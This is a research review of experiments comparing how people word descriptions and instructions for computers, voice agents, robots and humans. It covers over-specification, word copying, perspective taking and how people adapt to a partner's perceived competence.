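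The group talking to the supposed computer controlled and simplified their language more and produced more utterances, but most structural and pragmatic features of their language did not differ significantly from the other group's. More utterances don't necessarily mean more detail, because a caller can break one request into several short ones. That would be a sensible precaution with a listener who might mishear, and it would make callers seem to talk more if measured by number of utterances, but more briefly if measured by words per utterance.

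Over the three weeks, people who thought they were talking to a human changed how they solved the travel problems, while the computer group kept the same approach. Amalberti and colleagues attribute these contrasts to different beliefs about the agent's ability. With six people in each group, only a very large difference would have been reliable, so the lack of structural differences is weak evidence that there were none.

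In typed conversation, people wrote less when they believed their partner was a computer. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003), 130 students did an exercise in which they ranked 12 items, such as a torch and a mirror, by their value to survivors of a plane crash in the desert. Each student discussed the items one by one with a partner. The partner's comments came from the same script for everyone, but some students believed a program was writing them and others believed a student next door was. Students averaged 27.9 words and 72 seconds per comment with the supposed program, compared with 34.9 words and 89 seconds with the supposed person.

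Students used seven more words per comment with the person than with the program, but much of that gap may have had nothing to do with explaining. Shechtman and Horowitz counted remarks that served the relationship, such as compliments, advice, agreement and sarcasm. Students made 11.9 of these to the person and only 2.8 to the program. Over 12 comments, the gap comes to 84 words, and about nine extra remarks would account for all of it if each were about nine words long. Shechtman and Horowitz suspected something like this because the discussion of the items themselves seemed similar in both conditions, but they relied on casual observation and did not measure it.

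Students wrote less to the program than to the person even though they rated both as equally expert, so a belief that the program was less competent doesn't explain the gap either. The script had an assertive version and a polite one. Students answered assertive comments with more advice and commands of their own, but only when they thought their partner was a person. People may therefore start adding colour words when a machine does, but ignore whether it is assertive or polite.

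### The same amount, but different content

Speakers can adapt to a machine without changing how much they say. In *Conceptual Effects of Audience Design in Human–Computer and Human–Human Dialogue*, Horton and Schmader (2019) ran a Wizard of Oz study in which people described unfamiliar images to a supposed computer application or to a person. More of the descriptions given to the computer described only literal, geometric features. Descriptions that relied purely on analogy made up 18% of those given to the person and 8% of those given to the computer. A speaker might tell a person that a figure looks like a skater, but tell a computer that it has a diamond above two triangles.

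Afterwards the participants sorted the images into groups on their own. Those who had talked to the computer sorted more by shape. Describing the images geometrically seems to have changed how they saw them, not just how they worded their descriptions for the machine.

Of the results so far, this one best fits the idea that people imagine a literal listener. But it doesn't support the claim that they say too much, because a geometric description may be longer or shorter than an analogy, and either may be enough to identify the image. If a machine can recognise a skater, a list of triangles may even make the image harder for it to identify.

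People can also adapt less to a machine than they would to a person. In *Audience Design and Egocentrism in Reference Production during Human-Computer Dialogue*, Peña and colleagues (2023) compared how much speakers considered their partner's viewpoint when talking to a computer and to a person. Speakers who saw the computer more as a tool were more egocentric. When they saw it as a dialogue partner, they considered its viewpoint about as much as they did a person's. *Talking to…uh…um…Machines* (2025) cites this work and another study from 2022 as evidence that users sometimes choose wording that suits a machine poorly, even though they often adapt to it.

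This offers another explanation for instructions that are too short. The user may be treating the assistant as something without a point of view, like a calculator. If so, making it seem more like a partner might help, but making it seem less capable wouldn't.

### Can the differences between the studies explain the conflict?

| Year | Study | Task | Measure | Computer compared with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
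| 1993 | Amalberti and colleagues | Spoken travel enquiries | Utterances and features of language | More utterances, simpler language |
| 2003 | Shechtman and Horowitz | Typed discussion of survival items | Words per comment | Fewer words |
| 2007 | Maes and colleagues | Identifying objects on a screen | Over-specified descriptions | Fewer without feedback, no difference with it |
| 2019 | Horton and Schmader | Describing unfamiliar images | Kind of description | More geometric |
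| 2020 | Bannon and colleagues | Spoken instructions to move pictures | Descriptions that were just enough | More than for a young adult |
| 2023 | Peña and colleagues | Describing things in dialogue | Allowance for the partner's viewpoint | Less if the computer seems a tool, otherwise similar |
| 2025 | Dunn and Cai | Typed descriptions of shapes | Redundant descriptions | Slightly more in the first experiment, uncertain in the others |

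Differences in what the studies measured explain much of their disagreement. Only Maes and colleagues and Dunn and Cai clearly counted over-specification separately. The drop in words that Shechtman and Horowitz found could mostly reflect less small talk, and the rise in utterances in 1993 could be the same content split into smaller pieces. Bannon and colleagues' result would be compatible with Dunn and Cai's if speakers had mainly left out fewer necessary words when addressing the computer. That leaves one direct conflict, between the 2007 condition without feedback and the first shape experiment.

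The medium could plausibly explain the difference, because only people who speak have reason to fear being misheard and so use fewer words. The two most often contrasted results fit this explanation, since the students in 2020 spoke and the participants in 2025 typed. In the third shape experiment the partner spoke but the participants still typed, so it does not test the effect of fear of being misheard. The other studies provide little evidence either way, because their measures differ. None of the studies in this set tested the explanation directly by having the same people describe the same objects to the same supposed computer by voice and by keyboard.

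The tasks differ in how useful an extra word is. In some of the shape scenes, naming the colour or size halved the number of shapes the partner had to consider, so a helpful speaker had a reason to add it for any listener, and perhaps slightly more reason for one they had doubts about. When a screen shows four everyday objects with different names, the word "dog" already makes the right one easy to find. The tasks also differ in how much the partner talks. Dunn and Cai's partner described a shape on every other turn, which gave participants a style to copy and steady evidence that it could handle the game. Bannon and colleagues' listeners only showed an arrow or a question mark. When a partner talks, what it says may affect speakers more than whether it is labelled a computer or a person.

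People may adapt less to computers as computers improve. Wu and Cai predict this for language models because they attribute the older effects to beliefs about limited systems. They cite two recent studies on alignment. In one, people typing to language models converged on the models' words and style at about the rate found between humans. In the other, people copied a human assistant's sentence structures less when they believed the assistant was artificial. Neither study measured how much detail people gave.

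The results on over-specification show no clear trend over time. People over-specified more for the human in 2007 and, if there was any difference, slightly more for the computer in 2025. Growing trust in computers should have shrunk the gap without reversing it. Perhaps computers seemed too weak to benefit from detail in 2007 and able to use it by 2025, but a theory that flexible would fit almost any sequence of results. The studies up to 2020 predate ChatGPT, and Dunn and Cai introduced their partner only as a computer. Experiments of this kind have mostly not tested how much people say to a partner they believe is a current language model.

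Differences in measure and medium could together explain most of the disagreement, but this explanation was formed after the results were known and rests on only one or two studies for each combination. Chance is a serious alternative explanation, because a few experiments on a weak effect would be expected to give conflicting results when they have small samples, several outcomes and results close to the .05 cut-off.

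### How much over-specification is due to the machine

People give computers more detail than the task requires, but most of this over-specification has little to do with computers. In the three shape experiments, between 35% and 41% of all descriptions contained an unnecessary word. Even in the first experiment, which had the largest gap, the rate for descriptions addressed to a human was about three-quarters of the rate for those addressed to a computer, and in the second it was 96%. The 30.1% rate for a human is also almost identical to the 30% that Engelhardt and colleagues found between people.

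The first popular claim is therefore half right for simple descriptions. People tell machines more than the task requires, but they do much the same with each other, and believing that machines take words literally adds little detail that these experiments can reliably detect. That belief may affect whether people describe a figure as "a skater" or "a diamond above two triangles" more than it affects how many words they use.

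The opposite claim isn't supported here either. Dunn and Cai found no significant difference in any experiment between how often people gave a computer and a human too little information to identify a shape. But the scenes were easy and everything was in view, so people had little chance to forget what their partner couldn't see. The experiments therefore don't rule out the kind of omission that Peña and colleagues' work suggests.

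A scripted partner can't show whether people say more than a machine needs, but Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a real AI model in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. Over four rounds of text chat, people described 12 baskets with no obvious names, either to another person or to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. They knew their partner might be human or AI, but not which. Describing the baskets to the model took about 100 more content words than describing them to a person.

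Many of the extra words were probably a response to the model's behavior rather than a result of low expectations. It kept asking for unnecessary confirmation and chose wrong baskets, and participants rated it far below human partners for capability. It also isn't clear that people said too much. Pairs in which a human described and the model chose began with the lowest accuracy of any combination that Zeng and colleagues tested, and they did not improve over the four rounds. These people may have said more than the task required, but they often still said too little for this model, or the wrong thing.

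## How a machine's apparent ability changes what people say

People who think they are talking to a computer may expect it to understand less than a person would. They may also feel less need to be polite, or doubt that it has a point of view. So if people speak differently to a "computer" than to a "human", that difference can't show that beliefs about the partner's ability are the cause. A better test gives everyone a computer partner and varies only how able or humanlike it seems.

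### A basic computer and an advanced one

*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that Pearson and colleagues ran in 2006. Participants waited while a computer supposedly started up. Some saw a screen that said "Basic version", with a 1987 copyright date and an invented magazine review that mentioned limited features and a low price. Others saw "Advanced version: Professional edition", the current year and a review that praised the system's expensive, sophisticated technology. After that, the program followed the same script for everyone and made no errors.

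Participants and the computer took turns typing the name of an object and choosing the picture that the other had named. The computer sometimes used an acceptable but less common name, such as "seat" for a bench, and Pearson and colleagues tested whether participants would use the same name on their own turn. Participants tended to reuse the computer's words with both the basic and advanced versions, but did so more with the basic one. They also rated the advanced version as more competent, so the start-up screen had changed their beliefs about the computer as well as their choice of words.

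People can be much more likely to adopt a partner's word for something when they think the partner is a computer. In a 2004 experiment from the same group, participants first named an object twice using their own name for it, and each time saw their partner choose the right picture. The partner then used an unpopular name for the object. On their next turn, participants switched to that name 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer, but 15% if they thought it was a person. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reported five experiments with scripted partners, in typed and spoken conversation. People reused their partner's words more with computers than with humans, and more with computers that seemed less capable.

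### Why repeat a partner's word?

Suppose a stock-control program has just used the word "totes" for the shop's plastic boxes, which the manager calls "crates". The program presumably recognizes "totes", but the manager can't be sure it recognizes "crates". If the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that it does, and a misunderstanding wastes 20 minutes, then saying "totes" saves six minutes on average. At 99% it saves 12 seconds, which may not be worth using a word that feels unnatural. Repeating the machine's word is therefore an easy way to guard against misunderstanding, and it helps more when the machine's vocabulary seems limited.

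Insurance doesn't fully explain the 67% figure, because those participants had already seen the computer understand their own word twice. Branigan and colleagues conclude that people stay cautious about computers even when the conversation goes well. They contrast this with another 2006 experiment by Pearson and colleagues, in which the partner was supposedly a native or non-native English speaker. People reused the non-native speaker's words more when they got no feedback, but the difference disappeared once they could see that their own words had been understood. Some participants may also have taken the computer's switch to "seat" as a correction.

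These experiments are only indirect evidence about how much detail people give, because "seat" and "bench" are each one word and identify the same picture. Someone can doubt that a computer knows "bench" without doubting that it can fill gaps in an instruction.

Reusing a partner's words can still change how much people say. Branigan and colleagues cite a study of conversations between people in which native English speakers adopted a non-native speaker's phrase for a rocking chair, "the chair that can go back and forth". In another study, people said "pennyloafer" to distinguish one shoe from several others, and often kept using the word when only one shoe remained. The word was then more specific than the task required, but people used it because of the earlier conversation, not because they had a low opinion of the listener.

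In a 1991 experiment by Brennan, people typed requests for information to a partner they thought was either a computer or a person. In both cases, a human gave scripted replies. At first people wrote shorter messages to the supposed computer. By the second half of the conversation this difference had disappeared, and message length depended on the partner's style, with longer answers drawing longer questions. People's initial expectations of a computer therefore led them to write less, although length isn't the same as detail.

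### Voice and sentence structure

If people copy a computer's words to help it understand, they might copy its grammar for the same reason. *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices* (Cowan, Branigan and colleagues, 2015) tested this in spoken conversation. Sixty-three people first rated a computer by its voice alone. On a seven-point scale of competence, a humanlike synthetic voice averaged 4.77 and a robotic one 3.69. They also thought the humanlike voice belonged to a more advanced and flexible system.

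In the first main experiment, 42 people took turns describing pictures with a human, a computer with a humanlike voice or a computer with a robotic voice. A hidden experimenter played the computers' recordings. People could describe a picture as, for example, "a cowboy offering a robber a banana" or "a cowboy offering a banana to a robber." Participants used the structure with "to" in 75% of their descriptions after their partner had used it, and in 59% after their partner had used the other structure. This effect was 16 points overall, with 12 points for the human, 15 for the robotic voice and 20 for the humanlike voice, but the differences between partners weren't statistically significant. If people were copying their partner to help a weak listener, the effect should have been largest with the robotic voice.

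The two structures in that experiment are both common, so participants may not have noticed the choice. A second experiment, with 57 people, compared "the red circle" with a rare structure, "the circle that's red". The humanlike computer now used recordings of a real person's voice. People again copied the structure they had heard, and the partner made no reliable difference. However, the test wasn't very sensitive, because only 88 of 4,104 descriptions used the rare structure. Each partner was also tested with only 14 people in the first experiment and 19 in the second, so a moderate effect of voice could have gone undetected.

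The results fit an earlier experiment that used typed messages. In 2003, Branigan and colleagues found that people copied sentence structure more from a supposed computer than from a supposed human when the new sentence used the same verb, but copied both equally when it needed a different verb.

### Belief or automatic repetition?

Branigan and colleagues think that copying is partly automatic and partly based on beliefs about what the partner will understand. The automatic part explains why people copy even humans and advanced computers, and why they rarely notice themselves doing it. Because beliefs also matter, a start-up screen can change how often people copy even when the script stays the same.

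People's beliefs about a machine's ability seem to affect their choice of words more than their grammar. Branigan and colleagues suggest that people adjust to a partner's abilities only when they are at least partly aware of having a choice, and that a repeated verb on the screen might make the choice more obvious. Copying grammar may also do little to prevent misunderstanding. A user might worry that a computer doesn't know the word "bench", but few would expect it to understand "offering the robber the banana" and fail on "offering the banana to the robber".

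In Dunn and Cai's shape experiments, extra detail behaved more like grammar than like word choice, even though people can easily notice adding "blue", just as they can notice choosing "seat". People picked up wordiness from a computer about as much as from a person. The best place to look for the effect of beliefs on detail may therefore be the first message, before the machine has said anything to copy.

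### Accent and presumed knowledge

A machine's design can also suggest what it knows. In *What's in an accent?* (Cowan, Doyle and colleagues, 2019), 34 speakers of Irish English named pictures for a partner with an Irish or American accent. The researchers described the partner as either a person or a computer and gave its nationality. Participants had first studied a list of Irish and American names for the objects, such as "lift" and "elevator", so they knew both.

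People used the American name 23.8% of the time with American partners and 8.9% with Irish ones (p = .024). The effect didn't differ reliably between computer and human partners, although the smallest of the four groups had only seven people. The analysis used seven of the 18 objects, because the others didn't elicit the two expected names. Three objects (a spanner, a lift and an aubergine) accounted for 32 of the 40 American names.

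People adjusted their vocabulary to a partner's apparent background, but most still used the Irish names with an American partner. As with "seat" and "bench", the choice of name didn't change how much information they gave. Accent could affect detail if it made a user think that a machine knew neither word, because the user would then have to describe the object, but this experiment didn't test that.

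People may think a computer knows at least as much as a person. In *They Know as Much as We Do* (2017), Cowan, Branigan and colleagues asked 32 British people how likely a person and an automated agent would be to know the names of 15 British landmarks. On a seven-point scale, the agent averaged 4.60 and the person 4.19 (p = .016). Participants rated both higher for landmarks that more people in the sample could name. Whether the partner was British or American made no reliable difference.

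The researchers point out that people may trust a computer to store a name but not to recognise it in speech. A user with both beliefs might say "Stonehenge" without explaining what it is, but pronounce it very carefully. A single rating of how able the machine seems would hide this combination.

### Leaving the work to a capable computer

A machine that seems able may also lead people to expect it to see things from their side. *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (Loy and Demberg, 2023) reports three online experiments on this. Participants saw a round table from above and heard a recorded partner ask for an object on it. Sometimes the partner sat opposite and said something like "Give me the stapler on the right" when there were two identical staplers. Participants could choose the one on their own right (the egocentric choice) or the one on the partner's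 right.

The participants only interpreted instructions and moved objects. A later paper by Loy, Demberg and a colleague wrongly reports that they provided descriptions.

Loy and Demberg classified people as egocentric if they chose from their own viewpoint in at least five of the six trials when the partner was opposite them, or six of eight in the third experiment.

| Experiment | People | Ambiguous words | Share who were egocentric |
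|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 | Left and right | Human partner 81%, computer 89% |
| 2 | 220 | Front and back | Human partner 8%, computer 31% |
| 3 | 284 | Both pairs | Basic computer 38%, modern computer 60% |

The difference was not quite significant in the first experiment (p = .06) but was clear in the other two (p < .001). The choice of words mattered far more than the partner did. Loy and Demberg suggest that people used their own viewpoint because working out someone else's left and right is harder than working out their front and back.

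A separate analysis of individual trials also found that participants chose from their own viewpoint more often with computers than with humans, and more often with the modern computer than with the basic one. This is less convincing as evidence about perspective, because the effect should have appeared mainly when the partner sat opposite, and the analysis found no sign that it was larger then. Almost everyone chose correctly when the partner sat beside them, which may have made the two seating positions hard to compare.

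Loy and Demberg's third experiment is the most useful for studying believed competence, since everyone had a computer partner. In the first two, they removed 175 of 524 recruits and 114 of 508 for doubting the set-up, which raises the same problem as in the shape experiments. In the third, the modern computer had an up-to-date start-up window and a smoother voice, while the basic one looked old-fashioned and sounded crude. All participants were at least 35, so that they would recognise outdated software.

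People found the basic computer slightly harder to understand (an average difficulty of 2.33 out of 5, compared with 2.07). Loy and Demberg take this as confirmation that it seemed less capable, but a crude voice can be hard to understand however intelligent the listener thinks the system is. Some participants may have considered the partner's viewpoint more simply because they had to listen more carefully.

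Loy and Demberg's explanation is that people share the work of communicating according to what each partner can manage. If a computer seems capable, listeners assume that it has chosen its words to suit their viewpoint. Someone giving instructions might reason similarly and tell a capable robot to take "the box on the left" without saying whose left. But a user who expects a machine to word its requests helpfully may not expect it to interpret vague ones well, so these experiments can't show whether people give less detailed instructions to machines that seem capable.

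### The opposite result in 2011

Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011) had used a similar task and found the reverse. More of their participants took the partner's viewpoint when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person. Duran and colleagues also explained their result by how partners divide the work, saying that people made more allowance for the computer because they thought it couldn't make any for them.

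Loy and Demberg suggest that people's expectations of computers rose during the following decade. They also note that Duran and colleagues used 20 trials in which the viewpoints differed, compared with six or eight in the later experiments, and sometimes seated the partner at a right angle. Duran and colleagues included no unrelated requests to distract people from the ambiguity, and they described the partner without giving it a distinctive voice. Loy and Demberg argue that these differences in method could change how egocentric people were overall but shouldn't reverse the partner's effect.

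That argument is reasonable, but the historical explanation is still hard to test. The third experiment had no human partner, so it can't show that people make more allowance for an outdated computer than for a person. Only 22% of people paired with the basic computer mostly took its viewpoint, compared with 52% of those paired with a computer in 2011.

The explanation also requires people to expect more consideration from a modern computer than from another person. People might instead feel less obliged to accommodate a machine. This would explain the first two experiments even if people don't believe computers are good at taking another viewpoint, but it doesn't explain as easily why people made less allowance for the modern computer than for the basic one.

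### Able but not cooperative

People can rate a machine's ability highly and still not rely on it in conversation. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 people that ChatGPT had sent them one-word clues to objects on a screen. The clue might be "red" when the screen showed a red square and a red circle, and the sender was allowed to say "circle" but not "square". A sender who meant the circle could have said "circle", so "red" suggests the square.

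Participants divided 100 points among the objects by how likely they thought each was. They gave an average of 60 points to the object suggested by this reasoning, compared with the 50 it would get from guessing between the two. In an earlier experiment with the same task, the average was 71 when people thought the sender was an adult and 57 when they thought it was a four-year-old. Yet when Mayn and colleagues later explained the reasoning and asked whether ChatGPT could do it, most participants were highly confident that it could.

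The comparison is imperfect because the adult and child groups came from a separate experiment. The participants also had little experience with ChatGPT and were again interpreting messages. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a high rating for ability will show up in behaviour. Participants were asked about ability after a worked explanation, so they may not have been thinking about ability during the task.

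Cooperation may also affect people's descriptions, separately from ability. Peña and colleagues found that speakers were more egocentric with a computer they saw as a tool, which is consistent with Loy and Demberg's first two experiments. Mayn and colleagues explain that the difference from a human partner disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal, separate from the system running the experiment.

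### Hesitations

In the experiment in *Talking to…uh…um…Machines*, participants in Ireland also produced descriptions, naming objects on a grid for a simulated voice agent. The agent either spoke fluently or began its own descriptions with "uh" or "um". The Partner Modelling Questionnaire measured participants' beliefs before and after the task. The analysis covered 56 people, 30 with the fluent agent and 26 with the hesitant one, although the paper gives the total as 61.

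Sometimes the target was the smaller of two similar objects, such as two bones. If the agent could see both, the participant had to say "small" to identify the target. If only the participant could see the larger bone, "the bone" was enough. People often said "small" even then, though somewhat less often. Egocentric speakers can therefore say too much when they see an object the listener can't see, as well as too little when they know a fact the listener doesn't.

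The hesitations had no clear effect on what people said. The estimate for the use of "small" was too imprecise to rule out a large decrease, a small increase or no effect. The researchers cautiously suggest that people were more egocentric with the hesitant agent, but the estimated gap between the shared and private views was the same for both agents.

The hesitations seemed to affect people's opinions of the agent but had no detectable effect on their descriptions. Ratings of competence and dependability fell during the game for the fluent agent but held steady for the hesitant one. The researchers had expected people to think less of an agent that hesitated, and suggest that hesitation may have suited a game in which neither player could see everything.

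### Do questionnaire scores predict what people say?

Nine of the 18 word pairs in the Partner Modelling Questionnaire cover competence and dependability, six cover human-likeness and three cover flexibility. Doyle and colleagues checked the final version with 254 people. Scores stayed fairly stable when they repeated it 12 weeks later and again four weeks after that. In a separate sample of 117 people, scores were related to some measures of usability, as expected, but not to a general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things.

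These checks suggest that the questionnaire measures a distinct and fairly lasting impression of a system, but they don't show that the impression affects how people speak to it. Earlier results on this link had been inconsistent, and Doyle and colleagues developed the questionnaire partly so that researchers could test it.

The hesitation experiment collected both kinds of data, but its reported results don't show whether people who gave the agent higher scores described objects differently. The closest evidence comes from Dunn and Cai's third shape experiment, where people who rated a concise partner as more competent tended to describe shapes more concisely, but that finding relies on a single rating collected after the game.

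The flexibility scale, which includes "interpretive–literal", is the most relevant to whether people see a machine as a literal listener, but it may also be the least reliable. In the hesitation experiment, its internal consistency (how closely the answers to its items moved together, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.53 before the game and 0.76 afterwards. The figures for competence and dependability were 0.91 and 0.93. Because the initial flexibility scores were so noisy, researchers would need a large sample to test whether people who think a machine is literal give it more detail in their first request.

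## Instructions given to robots

Someone instructing a robot has to guess what it can see, reach and do, as well as what it will understand. The computers in the earlier experiments mostly had to choose or name pictures on a screen. A robot that packs wine glasses has to find each glass, grip it and lift it without breaking it. The shop manager might trust it with one of these tasks but not another.

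Adding detail to an instruction helps with only some of these doubts. If the manager thinks the robot's camera can't see the back of the shelf, they can say where the last glass is. If they think the robot's arm is too short, describing the glass won't help, and they would do better to move it within reach. Doubts about a robot's body can therefore change what people ask for without making the request longer.

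Fischer (2006), in *How People Talk to Computers, Robots, and Other Artificial Communication Partners*, infers what users think of a robot from how they reword failed instructions. In one study, 21 people typed instructions for a robot to measure the distance between two objects, and its scripted replies included frequent error messages. One user asked whether the robot could see anything. Another exchange shows a user whose "go left" produced an error trying "go East", an instruction of the same length, apparently suspecting that the robot understood compass points better than left and right.

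### More words or fewer?

Studies conflict on whether people give longer instructions to robots or to human listeners. *Do People Regard Robots as Human-Like Social Partners?* cites two earlier studies as evidence that people may give robots longer descriptions, and interprets this as extra effort on the robot's behalf. But in a study Carlson describes in *Older adults don't speak 'robot,' study finds*, 64 older adults in a simulated home asked either a robot or a humanlike avatar to fetch an object, and they used fewer words with the robot.

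In *Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation*, Li, Scalise and colleagues found that people wrote instructions of almost the same length for a robot as for a person. They showed online participants pictures of 15 coloured blocks on a table, with a silhouetted figure sitting opposite. Participants wrote instructions for picking up a particular block, addressed to the figure, which they believed to be either a robot or a person. Across 1,400 instructions, the average length was 14.4 words for the robot and 14.9 for the person.

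Bennett, Williams and colleagues, in *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, found differences in both directions with a single robot. Thirty-three people each arranged a small model of a room, with lettered boxes and coloured towers, and then told a listener how to arrange the full-size room to match. Everyone taught one human and one humanoid robot. A hidden person wearing a control suit and a virtual-reality headset always controlled the robot, but about half of the participants thought it was autonomous. The others thought a person was controlling it remotely.

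| Year | Study | Task | Words for the robot | Words for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Carlson | Asking for an object in a simulated home | Fewer | More |
| 2016 | Li and colleagues | Writing how to pick up one block | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| 2017 | Bennett and colleagues, "autonomous" robot | Explaining how to arrange a room | 73 | 87 |
| 2017 | Bennett and colleagues, "remote-controlled" robot | Explaining how to arrange a room | 205 | 102 |

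People who thought a human was controlling the robot used almost three times as many words with it as those who thought it was autonomous (p = .008). Participants had designed their own arrangements, and more complicated ones need more explanation. Allowing for complexity weakened the difference but did not remove it. Both groups saw the same robot, so its clumsiness can't explain the difference.

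Bennett and colleagues found that participants rated the human-operated robot and the autonomous robot about equally on how well they understood instructions, and rated both below the human. These ratings don't support the possibility that participants thought a human operator could use a detailed explanation but needed help with the robot's limited body, while an autonomous robot could do little with the extra detail. That explanation would fit the effort formula described earlier, in which a very weak listener gets a short instruction because more detail would be wasted on it.

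The 205-word average also comes from only 16 people, with a standard deviation of 182 words. Because word counts can't fall below zero, a spread that wide suggests that a few people talked at great length. A replication could find a much smaller gap.

The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differed. Picking up one block is a single action, so the writer mostly has to identify the block. Someone explaining how to arrange a room can also add steps, corrections and pleasantries, which raise the word count. The studies also asked about different kinds of robot, and Bennett and colleagues' results suggest that people may speak very differently to the same machine depending on what they think is controlling it. An average for "robots" is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers know what participants had in mind.

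In Carlson's study, some people described how to find an object ("go to the room on your right and go straight ahead"), and others described where it was. The "how" descriptions were longer and more detailed, but the "where" descriptions conveyed the location more effectively.

### Breaking an action into steps

People sometimes give robots smaller steps than they would give a person. In an earlier study that Li and colleagues cite, half of the participants broke an action into parts and described the path the robot should take. One participant in Bennett and colleagues' experiment told the robot to turn right 90 degrees, go forward for a quarter of a second, turn again and push a box for a fifth of a second. He had heard that a person was controlling the robot. He later told a human in the same room to move a box towards the wall for a fifth of a second. This is only one case, but it suggests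 that people may carry a style meant for machines over to instructions for humans.

Fischer compared how people instructed Aibo, Sony's robot dog, when it was silent and when it spoke. Participants told it to go to objects on the floor, and it moved in a fixed pattern whatever they said. The speaking version also said prepared sentences, such as an offer to go to the blue object. Consistent use of higher-level instructions, such as naming the destination object instead of each turn, rose from 15.4% with the silent robot to 41.2% with the speaking one.

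Fischer thinks a talking robot seems more sophisticated, so people leave more of the work to it. But the speaking robot's own sentences named objects as goals, and participants may have copied this. Fischer attributes the change in people's language partly to copying and partly to a changed view of the robot, but the experiment can't separate the two. One user, however, kept telling the robot to go forward even after it had offered to go to a particular object.

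The groups were also small, with 17 conversations in the speaking version and about a dozen in the silent one. If the percentages are shares of participants, they correspond to about seven and two people. If speech had no effect, a gap that large would still arise by chance more than one time in five.

There is better evidence that people add steps when they learn about a robot's limits. In *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication*, Scalise, Bisk and colleagues (2018) asked people to write instructions for HERB, a robot butler that had to move cups from a table to a tray. HERB used one arm, and its planning software had to find an order in which it could reach every cup. In a preliminary study, most of the nine participants began with vague goals such as "Place all cups in the tray". One started by listing every cup in order but got bored and switched to vaguer wording.

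The researchers then explained that HERB tests many possible movements and takes longer to plan when few of them work. They didn't tell participants how to word their instructions, but participants began writing long, explicit sequences, as did those in a larger experiment with 50 people and up to seven objects. Explicit sequences made the robot's planning time much shorter, but people found them more mentally demanding to write. Once the researchers said that HERB could also understand partial orders, such as moving one group of cups before another, some participants switched to those. Partial orders also helped the planner and took less mental effort than a full list.

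This supports the idea that people's beliefs about a robot's competence affect how much they say, since the robot's actual ability never changed. Scalise and colleagues suggest that participants at first assumed the planner was very capable, then spelled out their assumptions once they had doubts. But participants may also have taken the explanation they were given as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The experiments had no human listener, so they don't show whether people would at first have given a person equally vague goals.

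The original instruction, "place all cups in the tray", was detailed enough for the task, because a robot that followed it would do the job. But this robot needed more detail to plan quickly.

In a second experiment, another 50 people wrote instructions for tables with 24 objects. Most avoided full sequences, even after learning about HERB's limits. When told that the robot could use full sequences, they were still only about half as likely to write them as people with small tables. Planning gets much harder as objects are added, so the robot would have benefited more from a good order. But a list of 24 moves takes much longer to write than a list of six. Participants seem to have responded more to their own effort than to the robot's difficulty, so a short instruction for a large job may reflect how tedious the details are to write, even when the user knows that they would help.

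### Whose left?

When a robot is across the table from the speaker, an instruction such as "the block on the left" is ambiguous unless the speaker says whose left is meant. Li and colleagues found that people explicitly used their partner's viewpoint ("on your left") in 28.1% of instructions meant for a person and 20.6% of those meant for a robot. Carlson reports a similar pattern among older adults, who preferred their own viewpoint when addressing the robot and the listener's viewpoint when addressing Brian, the human listener.

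As with computers, people may doubt that a robot has a useful viewpoint or feel less obliged to adopt it. But the difference may be less certain than it looks, because Li and colleagues' statistical tests treated all 1,400 instructions as independent, although each participant wrote 14 and probably kept to the same habits throughout. In *Do People Regard Robots as Human-Like Social Partners?*, people described locations to an imaginary human or robot, and their choices of viewpoint were equivalent for the two listeners. Those choices also changed similarly for both listeners when the task became relatively harder for the speaker or for the listener.

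Leaving out the viewpoint was a bigger problem than choosing the wrong one. In a second study, Li and colleagues asked new participants to use the instructions to pick the right block. About 58% of the instructions used words whose meaning depended on the viewpoint, and more than half of those didn't say whose viewpoint it was. Participants took longer over these instructions and made more mistakes. The writers had given too little detail for the task, but Li and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often they did so for robots and for people.

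### Names and measurements

People describe objects to robots much as they describe them to each other, as far as these studies show. Li and colleagues' participants mentioned colour in 93% of all instructions, and often described a block's position in a row or its distance from a cluster. Li and colleagues report no difference between instructions to robots and to people in any of these properties. Colour words were useful in these scenes, so the 93% isn't evidence of the redundant description seen in the screen experiments.

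Users seem more worried about choosing words that a robot will recognise. According to Fischer, they commonly think that robots struggle with everyday names, colloquial language and metaphors, and they expect robots to need formal language. One user told a robot to go left to two boxes and, when it didn't understand, added a turn of about 30 degrees. Fischer describes another robot that had very good language abilities and failed because of the way people organised their instructions, but users overwhelmingly thought they had failed to find the right words.

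When people misjudge what information a robot lacks, they add the wrong detail to their instructions. If the missing information is which object is the goal, changing "go left" to "turn left 30 degrees" specifies the turn more precisely than necessary but still doesn't identify the object.

### Showing instead of telling

None of these comparisons counted how often people told a robot why they wanted something done. The closest evidence comes from physical demonstrations, in which people can signal what they are trying to achieve without words. In *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers*, Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008) asked 36 adults to demonstrate how to sort cards, tie a shoe and move rings between tubes. The adults demonstrated each task to pictures of three "learners": a three-year-old, an adult from an Amazonian tribe who was unfamiliar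 with Western culture, and a computer with a camera and a robotic arm.

Participants used fewer social cues for the computer than for the people (p < .001). The researchers counted glances at the learner, smiles, pointing, repeated actions and deliberate mistakes, which usually came with a shake of the head. A learner that copies every movement literally would misinterpret a deliberate mistake, which shows what to avoid, and a repeated step, which can mean "this part matters" instead of "do this twice".

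Demonstrations for the computer averaged 42 seconds, compared with 47 for the adult and 52 for the toddler. Herberg and colleagues compared cues per second, so the shorter demonstrations don't explain why the computer got fewer cues.

People gave the toddler more smiles than the adult and about as many of most other cues, which is evidence against the idea that people give fewer cues to any learner they think is incapable. Herberg and colleagues suggest that people doubted specifically that the computer could understand intentions. They cite a 2006 study by Killingsworth and colleagues in which people divided actions into larger units for listeners they thought understood intentions. Ratings of general competence didn't predict the size of the units.

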